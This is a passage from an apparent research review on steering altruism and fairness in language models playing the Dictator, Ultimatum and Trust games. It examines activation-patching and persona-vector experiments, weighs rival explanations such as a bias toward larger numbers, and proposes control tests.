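*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* steered both roles with a single direction that the researchers found in the Dictator Game. They gave Llama 3.1 8B $100 to divide, using two prompts that differed only in whether they called the model a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. On average, it gave away 46.4% with neither word, 49.1% when called generous and 22.1% when called selfish, so most of the difference between the two prompts comes from the word "selfish".

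The researchers compared the model's activity at the end of the generous and selfish prompts, just before it answered. From more than eight million features, they selected 2,048 that differed strongly between the two. Each difference had to have the same sign in nine pairs of prompts, which varied the sum, the adjectives and the wording of the task.

They then tested whether these features affect the choice by swapping their values between prompts, a method called activation patching. One group of 328 features was more active on reasoning problems than on simpler judgements. When the researchers kept the generous prompt but gave these features their values from the selfish one, the average gift fell by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the 27-point gap between the prompts. Swapping 328 randomly chosen features from the other candidates lowered it by only 0.6 points. The word "selfish"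 therefore seems to reduce giving partly by changing a fairly small set of features.

Next, the researchers combined the differences in 655 features into one direction and added it to the model's internal activity while it answered prompts with no persona. In the Ultimatum Game, this raised both offers and minimum acceptable offers, and subtracting the direction lowered both. The paper shows the size of these changes only in graphs, but it gives exact numbers for the Trust Game, in which one player sends money that is then tripled, and the other may return some of it. Adding the direction raised the average share sent from 16.4% to 43.2%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 2.8%.

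The change in offers is not very surprising, because the proposer's prompt is almost the same as the Dictator Game prompt, with a sentence about rejection added. The change in minimums is stronger evidence of a common cause, because a responder has no money to give away. If the model had merely memorised separate answers for the two roles, there would be no obvious reason for both to change.

### Generosity, fairness or larger numbers

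Steering towards "generous" made the model demand more as a responder, although a generous responder should accept very low offers. A fair character who refuses unequal treatment would demand more. The paper describes the change as "generous or fairness-oriented", but that description would also have fitted if the model had demanded less.

Every game asked for a whole number, and a larger number always counted as more generous or fair, so the direction might simply make larger numbers, or numbers near 50, more likely. Some of the features directly raise the probability of words such as "zero", "50" and "split".

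To rule this out, the researchers used the same direction on three puzzles with numerical answers, and the answers barely changed. But each puzzle has one correct answer, which may be hard to shift. Dividing $100 between a safe and a risky investment would be a better control, because it has no correct answer and involves no other person. The researchers also ran this task, but they did so to study attitudes to risk, and they plotted the answers without discussing them.

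The table shows how a tester could separate the three explanations. Each entry is the expected effect of adding the direction.

| What the direction represents | Offer | Minimum acceptable offer | Answer to "How much do you keep?" | Acceptance of a 20% offer, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generosity | Rises | Falls | Falls | Rises |
| Fairness, including to oneself | Rises | Rises | Falls | Falls |
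| Larger numbers | Rises | Rises | Rises | Little change |

The results so far cover only the first two columns, and could be explained by either fairness or a tendency to give larger numbers. Asking proposers how much they would keep would distinguish between these explanations and require only a very small prompt change.

Another option is to remove any preference for larger numbers from the direction. Ma uses this technique, called orthogonalisation, to separate the effects of variables such as gender and age in the Dictator Game. If *u* is a direction of length 1 that represents larger numbers, then

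*v* − (*v* · *u*)*u*

is the part of *v* that is independent of it. If this remaining part still raised both offers and minimums, fairness would be a more convincing explanation.

### A direction from outside the games

*Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) avoided some of these problems by finding its direction without a game. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 50 moral dilemmas on subjects such as charity and helping coworkers, with prompts that encouraged either altruism or self-interest. The direction was the average difference in the model's activity between the two kinds of answer.

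Adding the direction raised the average gift in the Dictator Game from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100, and offers in the Ultimatum Game rose too. A preference for larger numbers is a less likely explanation here, because the direction came from written answers to moral questions. A $55 gift is more than an equal split, which suggests generosity more than fairness. Testing the model as a responder would have helped settle this, but it played only the proposer.

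Steering away from altruism worked less well. Weak steering made the model slightly more selfish, but stronger steering raised offers again in both games. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not be the exact opposite of altruism in the model's activity. If so, testers need to find a separate direction to steer a model towards selfishness. Very strong steering also made the model's answers less coherent, and the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

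As with persona prompts, steering could change the model's words more than its choices. In a game about compensating someone for a loss, strong steering tripled the altruism score that another language model gave its answers, but raised the amount paid by only 50%.

Sun and Zhang also found a direction for expecting altruism from others. It had a larger effect than the first direction on the model's predictions of what another player would give, so the model's own altruism and its expectations of others seem to be partly separate. Offers in the Ultimatum Game depend on both. Steering only the expectations could show how much of a proposer's offer is due to fear of rejection, but Sun and Zhang tested only how this steering affects predictions.

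### Steering compared with prompting

Tak and colleagues, whose fear prompts almost stopped Qwen3 4B from gambling, also steered its internal activity towards fear. This also made the model more cautious, but it still gambled more often as the expected gain grew. The prompted model reasoned about the emotion it was supposed to show, while the steered model's reasoning became emotional in tone.

If selfish prompts also exaggerate behaviour, that could explain some of the abrupt switches in offers that Ferraz and colleagues observed. But internal steering had smaller and less reliable effects than prompting, so a weak steering result does not necessarily mean the trait has little influence.

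In *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, steering had more effect than personas on open models playing games similar to the Dictator Game. Steering reliably made the models' choices more self-interested. However, the personas described demographic or social characteristics, which do not imply selfishness, so the comparison is weak evidence about prompts such as "You are selfish".

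### How far the evidence reaches

Only the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B changed both offers and minimum acceptable offers with a direction taken from generous and selfish personas. That model is small and had to answer with only a number, so the result may not hold for larger models or for models that reason before answering. The 70B model played only the responder. The researchers repeated the probe experiment on Qwen 2 7B and got similar results, which makes it less likely that the method works only on Llama. However, the doubts about what the probe represents also apply to the Qwen experiment.

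The researchers swapped features between the generous and selfish prompts only in the Dictator Game, so the experiment also does not show that a persona prompt affects responders through the same features. Doing the same swap with a responder would show whether the persona changes these features without changing the decision, or barely changes the features. Either could explain why persona prompts often have little effect on rejections.

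Even a direction that reliably changed the model's choices in both roles could represent a learned idea of how fair people play. A model trained on text saying that fair people offer half and refuse low offers might store both facts as one concept, and strengthening that concept would change both choices. A better test would be to steer the model in the altered game, where a responder earns more by rejecting an equal split. Steering towards selfishness should then make rejection more likely.
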